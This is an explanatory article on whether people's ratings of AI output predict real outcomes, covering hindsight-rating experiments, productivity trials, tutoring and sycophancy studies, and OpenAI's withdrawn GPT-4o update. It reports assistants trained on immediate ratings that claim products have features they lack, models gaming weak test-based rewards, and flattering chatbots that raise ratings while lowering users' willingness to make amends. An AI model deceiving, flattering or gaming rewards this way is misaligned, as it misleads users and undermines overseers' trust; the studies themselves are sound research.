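With these values as scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 52 percent of raters would prefer the false advice before seeing the outcome. With the hindsight values as scores, it predicts that 82 percent would prefer the honest advice. Real customers might favour the false advice more strongly at first, because they would think they had saved $522.

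### Satisfaction rose while customers did worse

Liang and colleagues trained assistants for three tasks: shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. In each scenario, the customer had one firm requirement and could choose one of three options or none. The assistant could see a table of eight features for each option, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask the assistant about the features.

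Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customers, the raters and the simulator. For each task, it compared 11,000 pairs of conversations. The assistants were versions of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The team trained them with PPO, which uses a reward model to score new outputs during training, or with DPO, which adjusts the assistant directly to fit the preference labels.

The main hindsight condition was *partial hindsight*, where buyers learned only whether their product met the requirement. The smaller assistant had these results on 1,200 test scenarios in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

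| Training method and type of rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Because no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something unsuitable. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while utility fell. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern, and hindsight ratings improved utility in both. Hindsight ratings did not fully fix the problem, however, since a score of 0.18 is still far below the 1 that a perfect purchase earns.

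In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the assistants trained on immediate ratings. They varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
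| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the assistant's information supported about 73 percent of these claims before training and 39 percent afterwards. The probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the products still reflected what it knew much better than its claims to customers did, so training apparently hadn't confused it about the products.

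### The human study

The RLHS study also recruited 200 people online to shop in ten of the scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. The study then told buyers whether the product met their requirement, asked everyone for a second rating, and let buyers keep or return the product.

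| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant. Yet the assistants differed in utility by 0.59, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.38 to 0.80 if participants are independent. The actual uncertainty is somewhat larger because there were only ten scenarios.

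The experiment also tested whether the same question predicted true utility under two training methods. People's first ratings had a significant positive correlation with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but no significant correlation for the other assistant. Participants were randomly assigned, so the difference is unlikely to be due to one group having better judges. A customer's satisfaction apparently indicated a good purchase when the assistant was mostly honest, but not when it had learned in training to produce satisfaction directly.

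### Simulated raters and simulated outcomes

Human participants tested the finished assistants, but all the training labels came from the larger Llama model. To check how realistic the model was, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to compare two conversations in each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its choices about what to buy matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 69 percent. Using the majority view also hides the people who disagreed, and Williams and colleagues found that a small minority can matter a great deal.

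The assistants were also much smaller than current commercial ones. A more capable assistant might more easily find honest advice that pleases customers, or it might be better at misleading them. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate in a simple case. In the television example, hindsight would favour the honest advice unless the simulator gave C at least an 85 percent chance of playing 3D films. Replacing the large simulator with the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model reduced the utility after PPO training only from 0.18 to 0.12.

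Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's beliefs, because it can't influence them. But training could still exploit a mistake the simulator already makes. If the simulator consistently overrated one brand of television, an assistant could get better hindsight ratings by steering customers to that brand. Simulating whether a television has a feature is also much easier than simulating whether a city will cancel a fine, or whether a student will use calculus two years later.

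The simulation has to run long enough, too. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two assistants by at most

g^(N+1) × R / (1 − g)

where g, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the next step counts relative to the current one, and R is the difference between the best and worst possible result in a single step. If g is 0.9 and R is 1, the largest possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50. This guarantee covers consequences that come after the simulation stops, but not ones that the simulator gets wrong.

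Partial hindsight also leaves out the products that the customer didn't buy, which is the selective labels problem again. In one failed example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them for $950 and B for $770, but the assistant trained on partial hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought A, and its racks were adjustable, so a rater would have had no reason to complain. If no cheaper model was suitable, the purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, while an honest answer could have led to a score of 1. Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which raters learn about every option. It brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but it is rarely possible outside a simulation.

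More recent methods try to rely less on invented reactions. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares simulated users with recorded conversations, describes where their behaviour differs, and uses those descriptions to improve the simulation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses no simulator and trains the model on what users say next. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and repeats the request, training can use the repeated request to identify which parts of the reply the model should avoid. This feedback comes from real users who have seen the reply, but it usually arrives within minutes, so it can miss mistakes that users notice later. Someone who buys the wrong television might thank the assistant and discover the mistake a week later.

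*ReLiveGym* (2026) has AI agents work through weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, the agents can receive a record of their earlier commitments, what happened and how many false alarms they raised. A replay can't show how the world would have reacted to the agent, so the method suits forecasting better than giving advice that changes what people do.

### Rewarding checked outcomes directly

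For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a developer can skip ratings and reward correct answers or passed tests directly. Making an explanation more persuasive does not increase the reward, so training has no built-in tendency to favour persuasive explanations over plain ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions and problems. Correctness improved, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. Their false-positive rate rose much less than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so raters often said they were unsure. A company that chose between models by their ratings might therefore reject the one that was right more often. However, a correct choice with a poor explanation isn't good enough if people need to understand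 an answer to use it.

This approach requires an outcome that a computer can check quickly and reliably. *Wrong but Useful* (2026), a study of messages between AI models, compared a simple program's marking of answers with a language model's. The two agreed on at least 99.96 percent of answers that were option letters or whole numbers. That result doesn't extend to symbolic or ambiguous answers, where it can be difficult to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. An appeal letter is even less suitable, because the city may take weeks to reply and training needs thousands of results.

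An outcome that can be checked reliably can still be a poor measure of quality. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Training on this reward produced programs that handled simple cases and failed harder ones, and raters who also used simple tests approved more of the faulty programs. Training on all the tests worked better, but passing every test doesn't show that other programmers could maintain the code.

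Rewarding a model for correct judgments can also make it worse at finding mistakes. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trained models to judge whether individual sentences in an answer were correct. When the models were rewarded only for correct judgments, they got worse at identifying incorrect sentences during training. One possible reason is that errors are rare. If 90 of 100 sentences are correct, a model that approves all of them is right 90 percent of the time and finds no errors. The models improved steadily only when they received extra reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them.

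Developers sometimes combine several checks for this reason. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) applied the idea to medical exam questions. In a small study, 15 people preferred the resulting answers more than five times as often as those of a model without fine-tuning. They judged format and how clear and faithful the reasoning seemed, so this result is also a human rating. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the composite reward from that of the other fine-tuning.

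For appeal letters, even the city's real decision would be a risky reward. A letter that invents a medical emergency may win more often than an honest one, and a model trained only on cancelled fines would learn to invent emergencies. The developer would also need to check whether each letter's claims were true, and should ideally keep some measures out of training, such as complaints from the city or the results of later audits. The model wouldn't be trained directly to improve these measures, so if they got worse while the reward kept rising, that would be a warning that the reward had stopped tracking quality.

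## Trials that follow people after they use or judge AI work

In the training experiments, researchers chose the tasks, and language models often stood in for customers. Other researchers have recorded what happened after people used AI for their own work or problems, or judged AI output as experts.

Some of these people judged the quality of an output, such as a research proposal or a draft message to a pupil. Others judged their own gain, meaning how much better or faster they did because of AI. Gain is harder to judge because it depends on a comparison:

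gain = result with AI − result without AI

A programmer who fixes a bug with AI sees only how the work went with AI and has to imagine how it would have gone without it. In a randomised trial, a researcher can estimate the result without AI from similar tasks or people that didn't use it.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known comparison of this kind is now dated because it tested the AI tools of early 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June of that year. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

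Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their completion times.

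| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Trial result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers' later estimate implies that a task that would have taken an hour without AI took 48 minutes with it, but the trial result implies about 71 minutes.

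The completion times were also self-reported, which weakens them as a criterion. But reporting the time spent on each task is much easier than estimating the effect of AI, and the team had screen recordings of much of the work. Other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar slowdowns.

The developers' final estimate was close to a hindsight rating, since they had finished the work and reported their own times. But each developer completed only about eight tasks with AI and seven without, too few for a good comparison. If task times typically vary by a factor of two, a developer who compared the two averages would see a speed-up about three times in ten, even if AI truly slowed the work by 19 percent. Such errors would partly cancel out across 16 people, so noise alone can't easily explain why the average estimate was 39 percentage points too favourable.

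The developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work, much as the physics students mistook an easy lecture for a good one, though the trial didn't test this directly. The recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Some said that working with AI took less effort.

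The same developers were fairly good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Years of programming had given them feedback on which tasks take longest, but seldom on how long the same task would have taken with different tools. An error that affected every forecast equally would also not lower these correlations.

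Becker and colleagues warned against assuming the same slowdown in other settings. They found evidence that AI helped less because the developers knew their code well and the projects were large. They also expected more reliable AI systems to do better, even on the same projects.

### Measured speed-ups in 2026

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less time for the new developers (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

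Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among participants, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four. The average saving is 30 percent, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial will find 10 percent. This is another form of the selective labels problem, because people's opinions of AI determined which results the researchers could observe. The size of the bias is unknown, since the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about how much AI helps. METR also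 had trouble measuring the time of developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

Surveys avoid these recruitment problems but measure only what people believe. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of respondents' work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

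AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because it makes some low-priority tasks quick enough to do. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours on ordinary work without AI and one hour using AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 17 hours without AI, so the researcher can accurately report working about twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than an hour of ordinary work, the day produced no more value than a day of ordinary work would have.

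Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. As far as METR knows, only that trial has both survey and field-experiment results for the same people and the same measure, so nobody can say how much respondents overstated their gains in 2026.

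Company records suggest that real gains exist. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company made two coding agents widely available. They estimate that engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. (A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a project.) The increase lasted throughout the four-month study. The engineers already had other AI tools, so the estimate doesn't include any benefit from those.

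The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis accounted for differences between adopters and non-adopters. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. An engineer could merge more pull requests by splitting up the same work.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to get from the amount of code to the value of research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In Kwa's simplest model,

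increase in research output = (increase in code)^b × (increase in other work)^(1 − b)

where b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With b at 0.5 and no increase in other work, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. In a survey in March 2026, Anthropic's staff had reported a median increase of 4 times. For the model to agree with them, AI would also have to double researchers' output of everything except code, because the square root of 8 × 2 is 4.

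Kwa's best guess is an increase of about 2.5 times. This could be too high if AI writes wordier code or if researchers use AI to write code they don't really need. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, a more detailed version of the model gives an increase of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the model and its conclusion. Overall, the evidence makes a speed-up in 2026 much more likely than a slowdown like that of early 2025, but people's own estimates are still a poor guide to its size.

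### Pupils who practised with AI

Pupils can be wrong about their gains from AI too. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, a second used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. All then took an exam without AI. The table compares both AI groups with the group that had none.

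| Type of AI | Practice score | Exam score without AI | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | Did not think they had learned less |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same | Thought they had done better on the exam |

The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those who received hints thought they had gained an advantage that didn't show up on the exam.

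Practice scores would have misled a teacher too. In ordinary lessons, a pupil who solves more practice problems has usually learned more, so practice scores can help predict exam results. A chatbot that supplies answers raises practice scores without the usual learning. This violates the surrogate index's comparability assumption, because practice scores no longer predict exam scores as they did before pupils had AI.

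The exam tested what students could do alone. If they will always have AI in later work, a test that allows AI may be a more relevant criterion for some skills. But a student who can't solve a problem alone may struggle to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

### Tutors who approved an AI's messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which 17 expert tutors judged messages from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, before pupils saw them. The trial ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, an online mathematics platform.

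When a pupil got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. It had randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. It randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a tutor, who could approve, edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it.

The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters. They later found five factual errors and no harmful content. The platform recorded whether pupils corrected their mistake, whether they answered any later question in the unit correctly, and whether they answered the first question of the next unit correctly.

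| Help received | Corrected the mistake | Any later success in the unit | First question of next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The next unit built on the previous one, so the last column is like a grade in a follow-on course, but over a much shorter period. It shows a 5.5-point advantage for supervised LearnLM over human tutors (95 percent interval −1.4 to 12.4). The two kinds of tutoring had almost the same results within the unit, so a researcher who stopped at the pupil's second attempt would have missed the later difference, if it is real.

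The tutors approved most of the messages and the pupils did well, but the published results don't show whether approval predicted success, because they don't compare pupils who received approved drafts with pupils who received edited ones. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because tutors probably edited more when a pupil was struggling. When a tutor rewrote a message, nobody found out how well the original would have worked.

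This matters because many of the edits involved a disputed question about teaching. About 44 percent of them changed the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. The tutors may have been right to prevent frustration, or they may have removed a difficulty that would have helped the pupil learn. A researcher could find out by having a tutor check such drafts for errors and harmful content, then sending a random half of them unedited.

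Pupils' opinions were harder to compare because only 27 answered the survey. Those who had tutoring rated its helpfulness at 3.9 out of 5, against 3.6 for written hints. The ratings favored tutoring, as the results did, but the difference in ratings could easily be chance.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Experts often have to rate an idea before anyone knows whether it works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such ratings by having people carry out the ideas. They took 43 proposals for research on language models that expert reviewers had scored in an earlier study. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

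Si and colleagues randomly assigned the proposals to 43 researchers, within topics the researchers had chosen. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the central method. Then 58 experts scored the papers and code without knowing whether the idea came from a person or an AI. The table gives the average scores out of 10, and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out.

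| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

Reviewers had scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones on all four measures, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more after people tried the ideas out. The AI ideas ended with slightly lower scores, although with only 43 ideas the final differences could be due to chance. Some of those differences are statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

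The correlations measure whether reviewers could pick the better ideas within each group, and apparently the reviewers could not. The correlations for the overall score imply that, of two human ideas, the one with the higher first score would also get the higher final score about 55 percent of the time. For two AI ideas, it would be about 47 percent. But the correlations have wide 95 percent intervals, from about −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas and from −0.48 to 0.33 for AI ideas, so a moderate positive relation is still possible.

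Disagreement between reviewers also weakens the correlations. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation for the human ideas would be about 0.32 rather than the observed 0.16. The first scores would then be more useful than they look, but still a weak basis for choosing between two proposals.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, some reviewers scored a proposal on the assumption that its method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they also noticed weak comparisons with earlier methods or high computing costs. Some AI ideas were also attractive but too expensive to carry out as planned. Reviewers were enthusiastic about one proposal because it would ask native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers. The researcher who ran it used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised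 the lack of human judgment. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main result.

People spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ones. Less effort could have made the AI ideas look worse, or people may have stopped sooner when an idea wasn't working. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for how faithfully the papers followed the proposals, which makes poor execution a less likely explanation.

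The criterion in this study is also a rating, but it comes from different reviewers who could see the results. The effectiveness score is the closest to an independent outcome, because reviewers based it on whether the method performed better than established alternatives. The experimental results would be a better standard if researchers could put results from seven topics on a common scale.

For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research proposals from student teams, some of which worked with AI. Human reviewers, who had only the proposals to judge, gave those written with and without AI almost the same overall scores, while GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted ones higher. Si and colleagues' results suggest caution in using either set of scores to predict which research would succeed.

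After working with AI, students in Chen and colleagues' study also reported that it had been more helpful than they expected but had sped them up less. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, experience hardly changed the developers' estimates of their speed-up. Chen and colleagues' survey data included only 19 students assigned to work with AI. Nobody measured how much time it saved them, so it is unclear whether their revised opinion was more accurate.

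### Advice that people like and follow

Personal advice is one of the hardest cases because people may disagree about what a good result would be. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being one of the people in it, and read an AI's response. The team had chosen quarrels in which users of an online forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. In both, the team randomly assigned whether the AI endorsed the person's behaviour.

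| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of response quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would therefore tend to make it more sycophantic. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and reach the same conclusion about people's willingness to make amends.

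In these experiments, flattery raised ratings and lowered people's intention to make amends, but the team measured both straight after the conversation, and what people intend may differ from what they later do. Intention to make amends is also a questionable criterion when people describe their own conflicts, because the team deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and some participants may have had little to apologise for. The case against flattery is clearer for the imagined quarrels, where the forum's users had agreed that the person was at fault.

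Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, followed people for longer. In a randomised trial with about 2,300 people in the UK, participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters said they had followed its advice, but the advice had no lasting benefit for their well-being compared with a casual conversation.

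Following advice takes effort, so it is a stronger sign of approval than a high rating, but it was also self-reported. General well-being may also be too broad a criterion, since advice to see a dentist can be excellent without making anyone happier three weeks later. Comparing people who followed the advice with those who ignored it wouldn't solve this, because people with easier problems may be more likely to act.

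People don't accept everything an AI recommends. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. They could judge the justification by reading it, but they couldn't tell from the text how the advice would turn out. To test whether ratings of advice predict its results, researchers would need to collect a rating after each conversation, check whether the person acted on the advice, and record an outcome specific to the problem. If the advice was about a quarrel, for example, they could ask both people a month later whether they had made up.

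## What records from deployed AI assistants show

The trials followed a few thousand people at most, while a company that runs an AI assistant has records of millions of conversations in which people bring their own problems. When the driver with the parking fine asks for an appeal letter, the company can record whether the driver clicks thumbs up, asks for another draft or comes back the next week. It normally can't see whether the driver sent the letter or what the city decided, unless the driver mentions it later. It also can't see how the driver would have done with a different letter.

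### Approval of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched such records for signs of a harm they call *disempowerment*, in which a conversation leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They took a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

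A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, under its instructions the potential is moderate if an assistant tells a user that their neighbour could well be spying on them through the television. When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs in the conversation that the harm had happened.

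Severe potential was rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. The model detected signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048 percent of the total) and signs that they regretted actions in about 270 (0.018 percent). It detected no cases of users disowning a value they had taken from the assistant.

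Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8 percent of the clicks were thumbs up. The table compares each group's approval rate with that average.

| Group | What put a conversation in the group | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | The assistant endorsed doubtful claims or was far too confident | Above average |
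| Potential for distorted values | The user regularly relied on the assistant to judge right and wrong | Above average |
| Potential for distorted actions | The user regularly handed over significant decisions | Above average |
| Signs of a false belief | The user stated a false belief with new conviction, or acted on it | Above average |
| Signs of distorted values | The user adopted a value from the assistant and later disowned it | Below average |
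| Signs of distorted actions | The user acted on the assistant's guidance and regretted it | Below average |

This superficially resembles the shopping study of hindsight ratings, which asked everyone for a second rating, including people who were happy with their purchase. Sharma and colleagues' instructions for the last two groups, by contrast, require the user to express regret or something close to it, so low approval is partly built into the definition.

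Suppose 100 people send a message that the assistant drafted, 30 of them regret it, and three of those 30 return to the same conversation to say so. The classifier can count only those three, who will probably click thumbs down if they click at all. The 70 people who were happy with the message are never counted. The result shows that people who complain also tend to rate the conversation badly, but not how people who follow the assistant's guidance feel about it on average.

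### Why people with false beliefs kept approving

A user can be in the group with signs of a false belief without showing regret. The belief must be false or unfounded, and the user must show that they hold it, for example by saying that the assistant has opened their eyes. Anthropic's summary describes these users as having adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them, but under the instructions a clear statement of conviction is enough. Some statements of gratitude also count as evidence, so the group's definition partly selects for high approval, just as the definitions of the other two groups select for low approval.

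Even so, this is what you would expect from raters who never learn the outcome. Someone who sends an ex-partner a scripted message and gets blocked finds out within hours that it went badly, but someone who believes that colleagues are spying on them may never find out whether it is true. While they believe it, an assistant that agrees seems perceptive to them and one that doubts it seems obtuse. In the earlier model of hidden information, they rate the conversation at its believed value, which the conversation itself has raised.

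Some of these users had probably seen bad consequences. Conversation summaries mention lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, yet most users expressed continued belief instead of regret. In the most severe cases, users treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as further proof of a conspiracy. A person who loses a friend after accusing them of spying may conclude that the friend was guilty. To give a useful hindsight rating, that person would also have to learn that the accusation was false.

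### How far the approval figures can be trusted

Users choose whether to give feedback, and this alone could produce a difference in approval between conversations that confirm users' suspicions and conversations that challenge them. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied with each kind. If 2 percent of satisfied users and 2 percent of dissatisfied users give feedback, approval will be 60 percent for both kinds. But if gratitude raises the feedback rate to 4 percent among satisfied users whose suspicions were confirmed, approval for those conversations will be 75 percent.

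Timing could also explain some of the higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential. These conversations became more common between October 2024 and October 2025, while overall approval rose from 75.7 to 83.7 percent. If they were three times as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their approval about 1.4 percentage points above the overall average. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across topics but don't report a comparison within each month, which would remove this effect.

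The classifiers add more uncertainty. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model gave the same level in 74 percent of the 350 cases. It was within one level in 96 percent, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every case that wasn't severe. The team checked the classifiers for signs of actual harm on only a handful of real examples, and it found no real examples of distorted values to check.

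The study also had no control group. A user who regretted ending a relationship might have ended it, and regretted it just as much, without the assistant's advice. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they missed regrets that users expressed in a later conversation or only to a friend. For this reason, they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

High approval also doesn't mean that a reward model will give these conversations higher scores. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations with an AI's help, each designed to invite a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. The share of disempowering replies changed little when the model picked from more replies, so selecting with it neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged them.

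One test shows why disempowerment potential isn't the same as harm. A user with a report due at five o'clock hasn't eaten, can't concentrate and asks the assistant to just decide what to do. One reply orders the user to stop and eat, while the other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The reward model scored the order 0.838 and the other reply −0.139. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, they imply that about 73 percent of raters would prefer the order. The study classifies the order as disempowering, but a tired and hungry person may well be better off with it.

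### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, gave a fuller explanation.

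The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights on reward signals can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while user feedback scores them 5 and 9.

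| Weight on user feedback | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours flattery once the weight on feedback exceeds one third. OpenAI didn't publish its reward weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback reward.

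OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its standard tests of the model's behaviour were generally good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their feedback and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong decision.

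Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times story syndicated in Khaleej Times. The Decoder, summarising the same reporting, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

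An A/B test has the control group that the Claude study lacked, so it can show that a new model causes more approval or return visits. But OpenAI's test didn't measure whether users made better decisions, and adding more users wouldn't have changed that.

The testers were right this time, but one case isn't enough to conclude that expert unease is generally a better guide than user approval. Companies have little reason to publish cases where testers felt uneasy and the release turned out fine. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday, feedback and other signals from a much larger group of users had also revealed the problem. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

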